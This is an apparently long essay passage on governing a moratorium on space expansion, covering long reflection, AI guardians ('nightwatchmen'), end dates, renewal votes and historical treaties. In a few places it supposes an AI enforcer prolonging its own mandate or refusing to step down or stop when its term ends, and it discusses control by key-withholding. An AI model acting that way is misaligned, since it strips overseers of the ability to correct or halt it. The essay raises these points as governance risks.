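A decade without a large shift in moral opinion is weak evidence that values are settled, because such shifts are rare anyway. If they arrive at random, about once every 30 years, the chance of getting through ten years without one is e^(−10/30), or about 72%. That chance falls to 5% only after 90 years. To rule out shifts that come once in a thousand years with the same confidence, the panel would have to go 3,000 years without one. This is one argument for Ord's longer timescale. AI could help by producing arguments faster, in which case the rule should be based on the number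 of arguments examined instead of the time elapsed.

Quiet can also have different causes, and a survey of stated opinions can't tell them apart. People may have considered the arguments and agreed. They may have got tired of the subject, or they may be afraid to dissent. Some further tests would help:

| Cause of the quiet | In a secret ballot | When a strong new argument appears |
|---|---|---|
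| Agreement | People answer as they do in public | Most can answer it or have met it before |
| Fatigue | People answer as they do in public | Few read it |
| Pressure | Many answer differently | Many avoid discussing it |

These tests would miss pressure that changes belief itself. A reader of *AI 2040* feared that believers would tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful. Such believers would give the same answer in private as in public, and their assistants might supply a reply to every new argument. The organisers would need to compare these believers with people who grew up without such assistants, but if everyone had one, there might be nobody to compare them with.

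The rule would also give people reasons to manipulate it. A faction that liked the current majority view would want ten years without controversy, so it might try to block the publication of research that could unsettle that view. Opponents of expansion could prolong the ban by changing their answers every year. Even honest opinion might cycle forever, as fashions do, without getting closer to the truth.

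### Whether AI can settle moral questions

A deep reflection also depends on AI systems being good at philosophy. A reader asked why the delegates in *AI 2040* don't solve moral philosophy before they divide the universe, and noted that the scenario doesn't explain how its AI systems became competent enough to do so. An author replied in the AI Futures Project discussion that such competence "may be very difficult and not happen by default", and wished the team had thought about this more carefully. In the scenario, many people work for many years with AI systems of roughly human ability. The author hopes they'll make progress on the problem in that time, but they could do so only if they could tell good philosophy from bad.

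Claims in mathematics can be settled. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody has to read it all. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Three days after the release, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the 1970s. Those proofs also have Lean versions, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

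A computer could verify that totalism implies that a galaxy of barely happy people is better than an empty one, but it could not verify totalism itself. Mathematicians also rely on axioms that a computer can't prove, but they mostly agree on which axioms to use, whereas ethicists often disagree about their starting points.

Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, accepts that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable but still gives odds of about 60% that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. One argument is that humans already know things they can't check directly, such as that stars continue to exist after they recede out of sight. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but they gained some skill at philosophy along with general intelligence, and the same could happen with AI. However, reasoning might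 only make a mind's beliefs more consistent, so an AI that started from mistaken intuitions could end up with beliefs that are consistent but wrong.

The same essay describes a process in which human philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, whatever they conclude. The best systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on the fact that people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write. But every generation has to pass on a sound standard. If each has a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that ten in a row succeed is only about 60%.

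Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, has proposed a different approach, in which developers would train several superintelligences with different rules for forming beliefs, such as how much weight to give intuition or simplicity. They would test them on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the most accurate ones the moral questions. This is a sensible way to weed out bad habits of thought, but it would not help much if success in ethics depends on having the right moral intuitions, because a system can forecast elections well without them. Bentham's Bulldog would therefore use several methods and trust the answers on which they agree, which brings back the problem of shared causes.

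Researchers have also hoped that two AI systems could expose each other's errors by debating in front of a judge. But *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) points out that the results of a debate need to be checked against a known right answer, and contested moral questions don't have one. Without such an answer, nobody can tell whether the judge is learning to follow the truth or the better speaker.

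Evidence about present systems is mixed. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 language models on a six-stage scale of moral development. Most of each model's answers came from the top two stages, a far higher share than among people. Some models then chose the action typical of a much lower stage while justifying it in high-minded terms, so the researchers suspect that models have learned the vocabulary of moral reasoning without the reasoning. A moral philosopher writing in Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* takes models' success at deciding which of a vast number of requests to answer and which to deflect as a sign of real skill at a certain kind of moral judgement.

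The *AI Philosophy Competition*, now under way, is a more direct test. It invited essays written mainly by AI, with a deadline of 31 October 2026 and results due at the end of January. The judges, who include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, can tell whether an essay is original and well argued, but they have no agreed way to confirm that it is right about a question philosophers have disputed for centuries.

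### Whether a waiting society would think well

Critics of the long reflection question the assumption that more time leads to better thinking. They argue that a society without growth or competition might reason worse. Armies that misunderstand the world lose wars, and companies that misunderstand their customers go bankrupt. Without such consequences, ideas can spread because they are fun to hold or useful for shaming rivals. In an economy that doesn't grow, people can get richer only at someone else's expense, so they use moral arguments to compete for wealth. People may also take ethics less seriously once there is no poverty or war to confront.

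The critics are right that a reflection run like one giant university would be a bad idea, but growth could continue for a long time under a ban on leaving the solar system. The sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses today. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would take about 1,000 years to reach that limit. At 30% a year, which some people expect from an economy run by AI, it would take less than 120. So the objection that a ban would stop growth is weak against a ten-year deep reflection, but much stronger against MacAskill's 10,000 years.

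Some would rather reflect and expand at the same time. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* argues that any step in a chain of reasoning may be wrong, so people who think for too long without trying anything are likely to make a catastrophic mistake. If each step is 99% reliable, a 100-step argument has only a 37% chance of containing no errors. The reader concludes that reflection should not delay expansion by much.

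Space is a poor place to learn by trial and error, because results come back slowly and the trials are hard to undo. News from a society around the nearest star would take more than four years to reach home, and news from one in Andromeda would take 2.5 million. People would learn much faster from experiments inside the solar system. Responding to the nightwatchman proposal, a commenter on the forum copy of Forethought's essay suggests multiplying everyone's resources by ten and watching what goes wrong before multiplying them by ten again. The commenter counts about seven further steps before people would hold their full share of a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the sun.

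That seems a better plan than armchair reflection or immediate launch, and it's compatible with a moratorium. It would reveal more about how people behave when they become extremely rich than about what happens to a society that can't be reached for thousands of years.

### Waiting until the dangers are understood

The safety version of the condition requires knowledge about physics and technology. Jordan Stone's worry about vacuum decay and similar hazards is now called the "vulnerable universe hypothesis". According to a note in Forethought's nightwatchman essay, Damon Binder estimates a chance of about 25% that the best possible technology would allow anyone to trigger vacuum decay deliberately.

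A different kind of danger is that someone could send out armed, self-replicating probes to destroy every civilisation they find. Established settlements might fight them off easily, but the probes could first multiply undisturbed in empty regions for thousands of years. Nobody knows enough about the technology to say who would win.

Adding settlements reduces some risks and increases others. Suppose each independent settlement has a 10% chance per century of dying from a local cause, such as a plague, and a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a catastrophe that kills everyone. With N settlements, the chance that all of them die of local causes is 0.1^N, and the chance that at least one sets off a catastrophe that kills everyone is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N.

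| Settlements | All die of local causes | One destroys everyone | Approximate total per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.0003% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 63% | 63% |

With these invented numbers, six settlements are safest. A thousand are about as risky as three, and a million will probably destroy themselves within a century. The safest number depends on the inputs, but if each settlement can independently trigger a danger to all of them, adding more will eventually create more risk than spreading out removes.

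The settlements may not be fully independent. If they all consult similar AI systems, or if advanced civilisations tend to reach the same moral conclusions, a million settlements may carry little more risk than a few. But similar settlements could also all make the same fatal error.

If nobody can trigger vacuum decay, that risk is zero for any number of settlements. Taking Binder's estimate at face value, there is a 75% chance that settlers have nothing to fear from it and a 25% chance that a large civilisation is in serious danger. Research at home might establish which is true, or at least how much energy a trigger would need. Limiting how many stars one owner may control could be enough if a trigger needed the output of a hundred stars, but if a small laboratory could do it, someone would have to watch every laboratory.

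### A guardian on every probe

Forethought's nightwatchman proposal of 26 August 2026 is meant to make expansion safe even if such dangers turn out to be real. Each nightwatchman would act locally, before any damage was done, because distant help would arrive far too late. Its short code would protect property and forbid anyone to destroy the universe or create suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise the inhabitants could govern themselves as they liked.

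To enforce this, the nightwatchman would have to monitor large industrial sites, audit how people use computing power, and make sure that no new superintelligence in the colony could overpower it. Forethought also lists optional jobs, such as collecting taxes for public goods and enforcing contracts between distant star systems. For example, someone on Earth and someone in Andromeda might each agree to run a project for the other. If the partner in Andromeda cheated, the news would take more than two million years to reach Earth. A nightwatchman in each place could make both keep the agreement.

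The moratorium would then need to last until the designers had settled the code and built a guardian they trusted. Slow probes, or probes that can't copy themselves, could go earlier. The guardian must be in place before anyone launches a probe capable of winning a race or setting off a galaxy-wide catastrophe, because a guardian sent later might be unable to catch up or take control. Nobody yet knows how capable a probe would have to be to do either.

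Forethought thinks humanity will have learned about most of the dangers before it leaves home. If someone discovered another later, the nightwatchmen would get a message to look out for it. They would also accept changes to the code from a legitimate authority, for example after a universal vote. But messages take time, and the expansion of the universe will eventually put the most distant settlements beyond the reach of any message.

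The essay acknowledges several drawbacks. Launching the nightwatchmen would itself be a lock-in. A code that covers too much and resists change could stop moral progress everywhere, but rogue actors could rewrite one that is easy to change. Some people would regard the extensive surveillance as a loss of freedom or privacy, however well it worked. Switching the nightwatchmen off once galaxies have drifted apart would limit that problem, but nothing would then prevent astronomical suffering inside an isolated galaxy.

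A flaw in the guardian's design could also be disastrous. If one design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw and every colony uses it, there's a 1% chance that the protection fails everywhere at once. With ten independent designs, it's almost impossible for all ten to fail, but the chance that at least one has a flaw rises to about 9.6%. Using ten designs is therefore safer if each failure stays local, but almost ten times as dangerous if a single unguarded colony can trigger vacuum decay.

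Forethought's support for the proposal depends on a guarantee that the AI systems have provably limited powers. Forethought expects that people will eventually be able to build such systems, but nobody can do this for a superintelligence now. I think the proposal is therefore a reason to extend the moratorium for the time being, since it adds a very hard engineering problem to those to solve before launch.

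*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a related idea, in which the AI would first keep the peace at home around the time superintelligence arrives, so that people could reflect without locking anything in. It could also enforce the moratorium, and people could see how it behaved before putting copies on probes. It would still be dangerous, because an AI strong enough to stop every launch might also be able to refuse to step down.

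### Certifying that expansion is safe enough

Under a safety condition, somebody must decide when the danger has become acceptably small. The usual way to show that a machine is safe is to run it many times. After n independent trials without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Suppose the parties want no more than a 1% chance of disaster from a billion settlements. Each settlement's lifetime risk must be below 1 in 100 billion, and showing this would take about 300 billion trial settlements with no disaster, when humanity has only one solar system to experiment in.

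The nightwatchman would face an even stricter standard. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, over the whole future and all civilisations, to be far below one. If each of the sextillion (10^21) star systems that *For A Deep Reflection* mentions had one guardian, an expected total of 0.01 failures would allow each guardian a 1 in 10^23 chance of failing in its lifetime. No test could confirm such a figure, so the certificate would have to rest on mathematical proof. A computer can check a proof that software meets its specification, but not that the specification covers every way to destroy a galaxy.

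In *How stable is our vacuum?* (1983), the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays have collided at energies far beyond those of particle accelerators without destroying the universe. This is good evidence that accelerators won't trigger vacuum decay. It is less reassuring about machines powered by whole stars, because they might create conditions that have never occurred naturally.

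For those, people would have to rely on theory, and theories can be wrong. Suppose physicists produce an argument that nobody can trigger vacuum decay, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a mistake. If it does, Binder's 25% applies again. The remaining chance that vacuum decay is possible is then 1 in 4,000, however tiny the risk implied by the argument. A second argument based on different assumptions could reduce that chance much further, and would help more than another check by people who share the first group's assumptions.

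Dangers that nobody has thought of are even harder to assess. In 1500 no one could have warned that a solar storm might cut off a city's power, because there were no power grids and no one understood electricity. A long period without new discoveries of this kind would be encouraging, but it would not prove that none remained, just as a decade of stable moral opinion would not prove that moral questions were settled. Technological maturity would be a better time to judge, since few new inventions would be left to cause surprises, but people would have to know that they had reached it.

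No one can honestly certify that expansion is free of every danger. But an expert body could certify that it has examined a published list of hazards, that each is either impossible according to well-tested physics or needs equipment that a guardian would notice, and that the remaining doubt about these hazards is below some figure. People would still disagree about whether to accept a figure of, say, 1 in 4,000. Someone who cares mainly about those now alive might think distant galaxies aren't worth that risk, while someone who wants to fill those galaxies with happy lives might take it at once if the only alternative were to stay at home forever.

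## Ending it on a fixed date unless it is renewed

A moratorium can end on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2100, without anyone having to judge whether people have reflected enough or whether expansion has become safe enough. Others could dispute either judgement.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares ways to end a different ban, a cap on the computing power that states may use to train an AI system. Finke grades each by how accurately it tracks the danger, how easily the parties can verify it, how much sovereignty it leaves them and whether earlier treaties have used it. A fixed time limit does very well on verification and has good precedents. It is weak on accuracy, which Finke ranks highest, because the danger may not have passed when the date arrives.

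A fixed end date also limits the enforcer's power in advance, because its authority expires unless the parties grant a new term. If the ban instead lasted until somebody certified that expansion was safe, an AI enforcer might supply much of the evidence, and it could prolong its own mandate by identifying more hazards to study. The date is only a legal limit, since a powerful AI might refuse to stop when its term ends. Finke mentions proposals in which signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding them. Designers might build the enforcer the same way, so that it stops working without new keys each term, but then anyone able to withhold a key could end the ban alone.

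### Explicitly temporary commitments

In Forethought's August 2025 essay, MacAskill calls rules of this kind "explicitly temporary commitments". Every major new law or institution would carry a reauthorization clause, so it would expire after a set term, such as 20 years, unless people decided to renew it. He worries that advanced AI could make commitments permanent. Laws now weaken as officials retire and governments fall, but an AI system could keep applying the original text indefinitely.

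MacAskill thinks temporary rules are especially suitable where nobody yet has the wisdom to decide well, and one of his examples is the use of space resources. A moratorium would then last only until the next decision, so nobody would have to estimate how long humanity needs in total.

A note in Forethought's *Article Series* recommends "explicitly interim governance arrangements" for a coalition of democracies that builds human-level AI, because such a project could turn into a world government. A body able to stop every launch from the solar system would raise much the same concern.

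### Jefferson's nineteen years and Madison's reply

MacAskill cites Thomas Jefferson as an early supporter. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, Jefferson asked whether one generation may bind the next. He started from the premise that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", which means the living may use it and enjoy what it produces, while the dead have no rights over it.

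Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members all come of age on the same day, at 21, and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could take on a debt for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for one. In a real society people are born and die every day, so he set the limit at the time it would take for half the adults alive at the signing to die. From a French table of 23,994 deaths, he calculated that a society with that many births a year would contain 348,417 people over 21, half of whom would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every debt, law and constitution should expire within that time.

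One objection is that the next generation can always repeal a law it dislikes. Jefferson answered that representation is unequal, factions take over public councils and bribery corrupts them, so in practice letting a law expire is far easier than repealing it.

His calculation can't set the length of a moratorium, because it relies on people dying. If medicine after superintelligence let most adults live for a million years, half the signatories would still be alive long after the first probes could have reached other galaxies. Ending the ban once newcomers outnumber the signatories could end it too soon, since people who can copy digital minds might create enough newcomers within days.

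Jefferson's principle also counts against letting the ban lapse too early, because a probe launched at nearly the speed of light commits later generations forever, while a moratorium restrains them only for a time. An early lapse could start the kind of race in space that his letter describes for land. If a society has made no rules for land whose owner has died, he wrote, "it will be taken by the first occupants".

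In his reply of 4 February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison called the idea a great one and then listed what would go wrong. A constitution revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and a late renewal could leave the country without a government. Some debts, such as those taken on to repel an invasion, benefit the unborn, and 19 years might be too short to repay them. Unless legislators renewed ordinary laws in time, most property rights would become "absolutely defunct", and people who wanted the old distribution back would fight those who wanted a new one. Property would lose value as the date approached, and the uncertainty would favour the shrewdest and most enterprising people.

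Madison also argued that the obstacles to repealing a bad law make it just as hard to re-enact a good one. He preferred "tacit assent", under which a law stays in force unless people explicitly object. But he accepted that expiry dates could be useful in particular cases.

A moratorium may be one of those cases, because it creates no property rights beyond the solar system that could lapse. Dividing the universe does create such rights, so Madison's objection is a good reason not to put an expiry date on the shares. His fear about the most enterprising applies to the moratorium too, because if it expires with nothing in its place, whoever has prepared best has the advantage.

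### Intelsat's interim agreements

MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its interim agreements came into force on 20 August 1964. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain that the United States wanted to start quickly on favourable terms, and in exchange it agreed to negotiate again later. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. MacAskill thinks other countries joined partly because the deal was temporary.

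The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) set a timetable for replacing the interim arrangements with permanent ones. The governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The US government then had three months to call a conference, and the parties would aim to have the new arrangements in force by 1 January 1970. The parties also agreed in advance that, among other terms, the permanent organisation would protect members' existing investments and give every party a chance to help shape general policy.

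The committee reported in December 1968, and the first conference opened on 24 February 1969. Negotiators agreed on a text in May 1971, after two more conferences and a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia. The permanent agreements came into force in February 1973, three years late. The United States gave up its majority and accepted a cap of 40%.

So a dominant power will sometimes keep a promise to renegotiate. But Intelsat is poor evidence for automatic expiry, because the interim agreement had no expiry date and, under Article XV, stayed in force until the permanent one replaced it. If it had lapsed on 1 January 1970, a working satellite network would have had no governing treaty for three years.

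The United States also needed other countries to build ground stations or host them. A country that leads in probes might need nothing from other countries, and so would have less reason to give up its advantage.

### Calendar time and computing time

A law could also expire after a certain amount of computation, a measure MacAskill calls "subjective" time. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so a digital mind that runs twice as fast has the same experience in half the time.

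In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei expects powerful AI to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world may slow it down. For an AI that fast, a 20-year ban would last 200 to 2,000 subjective years. If the ban were set at 20 subjective years instead, it would end after between ten weeks and two years on the calendar.

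The world can also change a great deal during one fixed term. If AI fits a century of technological progress into a decade, as Forethought argues, a 20-year term covers 200 years of progress at the old rate. Reviewing a law after that much change would be like reviewing one today that was written in 1826, before the first railway between two cities.

Measuring the ban's length in computation instead of years would avoid such long gaps, but the reviews could soon come too fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity for AI had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Suppose the ban lasts until AI systems have used as much computation as today's capacity would supply in 20 years. If that growth continued, the ban would last about 3.1 years. Renewing it for the same amount of computation would add about eight months, and a second renewal would add about five.

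The answer also depends on what the treaty counts. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a 20-year budget of agent work would last 2.3 years.

AI systems could also use up the budget without any of them thinking for long. A million copies that each run for one day use more than 2,700 years of computing time, but each has only a day to reflect. Anyone who wanted the ban to end sooner could run computers on pointless tasks. Drafters could require both a minimum period, such as 20 calendar years, and a set amount of work on the questions that motivated the ban. Humans would then have time to follow the arguments, and the ban could not expire before anyone had examined them.

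### If nobody decides

The parties also need a default rule for what happens if they don't decide by the deadline. The ban could lapse unless they agree to extend it, or continue unless they agree to end it. Jefferson argued for lapse and Madison for continuation. MacAskill's reauthorization clauses use lapse, although Intelsat, his example, used continuation.

If the moratorium lapses unless renewed, a party that wants to launch has a reason to stall. It can prevent a renewal, perhaps by boycotting the conference or asking for another study, without having to persuade anyone that expansion is safe.

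Letting the moratorium continue by default invites endless renewal. A party that prefers the status quo can use the same tactics to keep the moratorium from ending, and cautious leaders can always leave the decision to their successors. Both problems get worse as more parties gain the power to block a decision.

If a moratorium treaty has no clause on how it ends, it will usually stay in force under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 56, which Finke quotes, a party can't withdraw from a treaty that has no clause on ending or leaving it, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Under Article 54, the parties can end any treaty if they all consent.

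Treaties without an end date can still end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives two examples. In 1994, governments replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 with the agreement that created the World Trade Organization. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban intermediate-range missiles indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019, saying that Russia had broken the treaty, and Russia abandoned it in 2025.

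Letting the ban lapse by mistake is probably irreversible, because nobody can recall the probes. If the parties continue the ban by mistake, they can end it a year later, provided they can still agree to do so. Drafters could therefore combine the rules by having the ban continue past its first deadline for a limited number of terms, then lapse at an outer limit that nobody could extend.

### How long a term should be

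Proposals for the length of the period of reflection range from a few years, with help from AI, to a million years, so any fixed end date is a guess.

Renewal makes a bad guess less serious, but short terms under a lapse rule can't sustain a very long ban. Suppose each term lasts 20 years and each renewal has a 90% chance of passing. The ban then has a 66% chance of lasting a century, which takes four renewals, and less than a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years, which takes 49. For a 90% chance of reaching 1,000 years, each renewal would need about a 99.8% chance of passing.

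Terms like these might suit a few decades of reflection. The thousands of years that Ord considers ideal would require much longer terms or a continuation rule.

### Getting ready for the day after

With a fixed date, everyone also knows when the moratorium could end and can prepare for it. Finke warns that AI developers who expect a limit to expire could spend the remaining time preparing, and that interested groups could concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision.

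If launches become lawful on 1 January 2100, every party will want its launchers built and its probes fuelled by the day before. The last days are especially dangerous because a party that launches one day early gains a lead that rivals may never make up, and the authority to punish it may expire the next morning. Rivals who expect this have a reason to launch two days early. The ban could also cover preparations, but that would be harder to enforce because the same solar collectors could power a city or a launch system.

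A fixed date also stays the same whatever outsiders do in the meantime. For AI, Finke proposes letting members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Four months is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could respond before an outsider caught up. But robots might build a launch system for probes much faster, so an emergency exit might start the race it was meant to respond to. It would be safer if the enforcer could stop outsiders as well as members.

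Strong parties may also prefer to wait for the date instead of bargaining, even though the ban was supposed to give everyone time to negotiate. Suppose a party has a 40% chance of winning a race today but expects its chance to be 60% when the ban lapses. If it values a share at its square root, as in the earlier example, it would accept any share above 16% to avoid a race now. But each year of delay improves its position, so if it can wait, it will demand at least 36%.

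### A fallback division

The parties could deal with much of this by agreeing at the start on a fallback division, a complete formula for the shares that takes effect if they reach no better agreement by the deadline. Five parties might settle on 20% each. Launches would become lawful on that date, but the enforcer would stay in place to protect the shares.

The strong party then has much less to gain by waiting. It values a race with a 60% chance of victory at 0.6, but a fallback share of 20% at only 0.447, so it should accept an offer of 25% today, which it values at 0.5. It would also gain nothing by launching a day early, because the enforcer would still protect everyone else's share.

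If the fallback is better for one party than anything it could negotiate, that party will stall until the deadline to get it. Shares based on population would give India about 18% and the United States about 4%, so India would have good reason to do so. One remedy is to make the fallback slightly worse for everyone, which might mean giving each of the five parties 18% and keeping the last 10% closed for another thousand years. All five could then gain by agreeing before the deadline to open that 10% sooner. If they missed the deadline, the enforcer would have to keep the 10% closed, even if all five later asked for it to be opened.

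A fallback moves the hardest bargaining to the beginning, because negotiating it in effect means negotiating how to divide the resources. Agreement is easier then because the parties know least about their future strength, but if they fail to agree, there may be no moratorium at all. A fallback also doesn't prevent moral error. The parties could limit the damage by opening only part of the resources at the deadline, or by allowing only scientific missions at first.

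Finke instead proposes limiting AI for a fixed period and founding a new organisation on the first day to specify the conditions under which development could safely resume. Applied to a moratorium on expansion, this would make the date a deadline for choosing an end condition. The advantage is that nobody has to write a good test in the first year, when people know least. But if the organisation fails to produce one, the parties are left with the default rule they chose.

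### Combining a date with the other conditions

A treaty could combine a fixed end date with an agreed division and a finished reflection. The numbers below are invented, only to show how these rules would interact. Suppose that each year the parties have a 2% chance of agreeing on a division, the reflection independently has a 1% chance of finishing, and the ban ends after 100 years at the latest.

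If either condition is enough to end the ban, the ban has a 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702 chance of lasting through each year. Without the 100-year limit, it would last an average of 1/0.0298, or about 34 years. The chance of it reaching the limit is 0.9702^100, or about 5%.

If the treaty requires both conditions, the average wait without the limit is 1/0.02 + 1/0.01 − 1/0.0298, or about 116 years. The chance of meeting both within a century is (1 − 0.98^100) × (1 − 0.99^100), or about 55%, so the ban reaches the limit 45% of the time. Other limits give very different results:

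| Limit | Chance of reaching it if either condition is enough | Chance of reaching it if both are required |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 55% | 94% |
| 50 years | 22% | 75% |
| 100 years | 5% | 45% |
| 200 years | 0.2% | 15% |

If either condition is enough to end the ban, about two-thirds of the endings before the 100-year limit happen because a division is agreed before the reflection is finished. Someone mainly worried about moral error should therefore want both to be required. But the ban then reaches the limit almost half the time, so what happens at the limit matters as much as the conditions.

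The 45% consists of three situations. In about 32% of all cases, the parties have agreed on a division but are still reflecting. In 8% they have finished reflecting but have not agreed on a division, and in 5% they have done neither. They would therefore need the fallback division only in the last two situations, which make up about 13% of all cases.

The two conditions are unlikely to be independent in practice. People who agree about ethics will probably find it easier to agree on shares, which would shorten the wait until both conditions are met but lengthen the wait until either one is. The yearly chance of meeting each condition would probably also change over time. Negotiators often settle just before a deadline, but a party that expects to win the race after the moratorium lapses might refuse to settle.

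The default rule could also depend on what is still missing when the date arrives. If the parties have agreed on a division and only the reflection is unfinished, the ban could lapse without starting a race. If they have neither a division nor a fallback, extending the ban for one more term would be safer.

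## How a temporary ban could become permanent

Robin Hanson thinks the parties to a moratorium might never end it, even though extending it for one more term looks safe because they can always end it later. In a 2021 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he called the long reflection "a spectacularly bad idea". He objects to any regime that would stop every kind of practically irreversible change, not just cosmic expansion, for centuries or longer while people discuss what is valuable.

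### Hanson's case

Hanson starts by observing that irreversible change is common. People's choices tend to move together because they share expectations and want similar things. Within a few decades, many small choices can add up to a change so broad and deep that reversing it would be enormously expensive. For example, millions of people bought cars, moved further from work and voted for roads. Together, these choices rebuilt the world's cities around cars, though nobody had decided to do that, and it would now cost a fortune to go back.

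A ban on irreversible change would therefore have to reach into ordinary life. An authority can prevent nuclear war by watching a few governments and their factories, but to stop society from drifting it must be able to overrule almost everyone. Ord hopes to make humanity secure with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints", but Hanson thinks that stopping all such change would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing wars, asteroid strikes or pandemics, enough to deserve the name "world government".

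This government would itself transform society. People would grow used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to regard it as proper or even ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it in place, and Hanson sees "a very real possibility that this regime could continue forever".

He also quotes an earlier critic, Felix Stocker, who doubted that anyone could sustain a long reflection without authoritarian institutions to stop people from acting in their own interest. Stocker asked why people who had managed to run a collective philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

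If Hanson is right, nobody should start a general ban. The best time to refuse is at the beginning, while people still remember another way of life and no world government can overrule them. Some critics, including Larks (2022) in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, want humanity to reflect and expand at the same time. Larks fears that a society without growth would reason badly.

### Whether the case applies to a ban on launches

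Hanson accepts that people could perhaps hold back a few kinds of change for a while. A moratorium on interstellar launches might need to do only that.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as irreversible. For Hanson, a change is irreversible in practice if reversing it would take too much money and coordination. Defenders of the long reflection can restrict the term to changes that no amount of money could undo, which would include launching a probe at 99% of light speed but few social changes.

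The easier it is for the enforcer to detect launches, the narrower a launch ban could be. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99% of light speed takes about 5.5 × 10^17 joules, roughly what humanity now uses in eight hours. Hiding a launcher that powerful would be very hard today, though perhaps not in an economy that captures much of the sun's output.

At 1% of light speed, the same probe needs only about 4.5 × 10^12 joules, which a large power station produces in an hour or so. But the enforcer could chase it. After a year the probe would be a hundredth of a light year away, and an interceptor at 10% of light speed would catch it in about six weeks. If the enforcer can find and catch slow probes, it only needs to police the largest launchers. Otherwise it has to watch every workshop with a good power supply, and Hanson's objection to world government applies almost in full.

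### Conditions that nobody can show to be met

A ban can last a long time simply because nobody can prove that it should end. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Ord asks that humanity be "sufficiently confident in the broad shape" of its aims before each bold and potentially irreversible action. He doesn't say how much confidence is sufficient. Dai's proposal in *The Long (Self-)Correction* is even more open-ended, since it involves fixing human flaws through a process that "may or may not end up succeeding".

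Research also tends to raise new questions. Suppose the parties decide to wait until they have answered 20 key questions and any others that the answers raise. If each answer raises r new questions on average, they can expect to answer 20/(1 − r) in total. That is 40 questions if r is 0.5, 200 if r is 0.9 and 2,000 if r is 0.99. If r is 1 or more, the expected number is infinite.

Those who want the ban to continue only have to point to something that is still unknown, so they never have to defend a permanent ban. Governments adopted a ban on commercial whaling in 1982 and promised to review it by 1990, but it is still in force.

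### How one refusal can keep a ban in force

Even a clear condition may need a vote to confirm that the world has met it. If n parties must all agree, and each does so with an independent probability p, the vote passes with probability p^n. This falls quickly as the number of parties grows:

| Parties | Chance that each agrees | Chance that all agree | Average number of votes until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
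| 5 | 90% | 59% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 90% | 12% | 8 |
| 20 | 99% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.6% | 169 |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 2.7 |

Suppose a ban continues unless all 20 parties vote to end it, and each party independently has a 90% chance of agreeing. The ban then has an 88% chance of surviving each vote. If the parties vote every 20 years, it lasts about 160 years on average. With 100 parties, each 95% likely to agree, it lasts about 3,400 years on average.

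If the ban instead lapses unless all 20 vote to renew it, and each again has a 90% chance of doing so, it has an 88% chance of ending at the first deadline and a 1.5% chance of surviving two. The unanimity rule therefore favors whichever outcome is the default, whether that is keeping the ban or ending it.

These figures assume that the parties decide separately and reconsider from scratch at every vote, but real governments do neither. If all 20 rely on the same scientific report or similar AI advisers, they may all agree or all refuse. If they always voted the same way, the vote would pass 90% of the time, however many parties there were.

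Governments may also hold the same position forever. Suppose each party has a 90% chance of favouring expansion but never changes its mind. The first vote still has a 12% chance of passing, but if it fails, every later vote fails too, so the ban has an 88% chance of being permanent. If the parties reconsidered each time, the chance of 50 failures in a row would be only about 0.15%.

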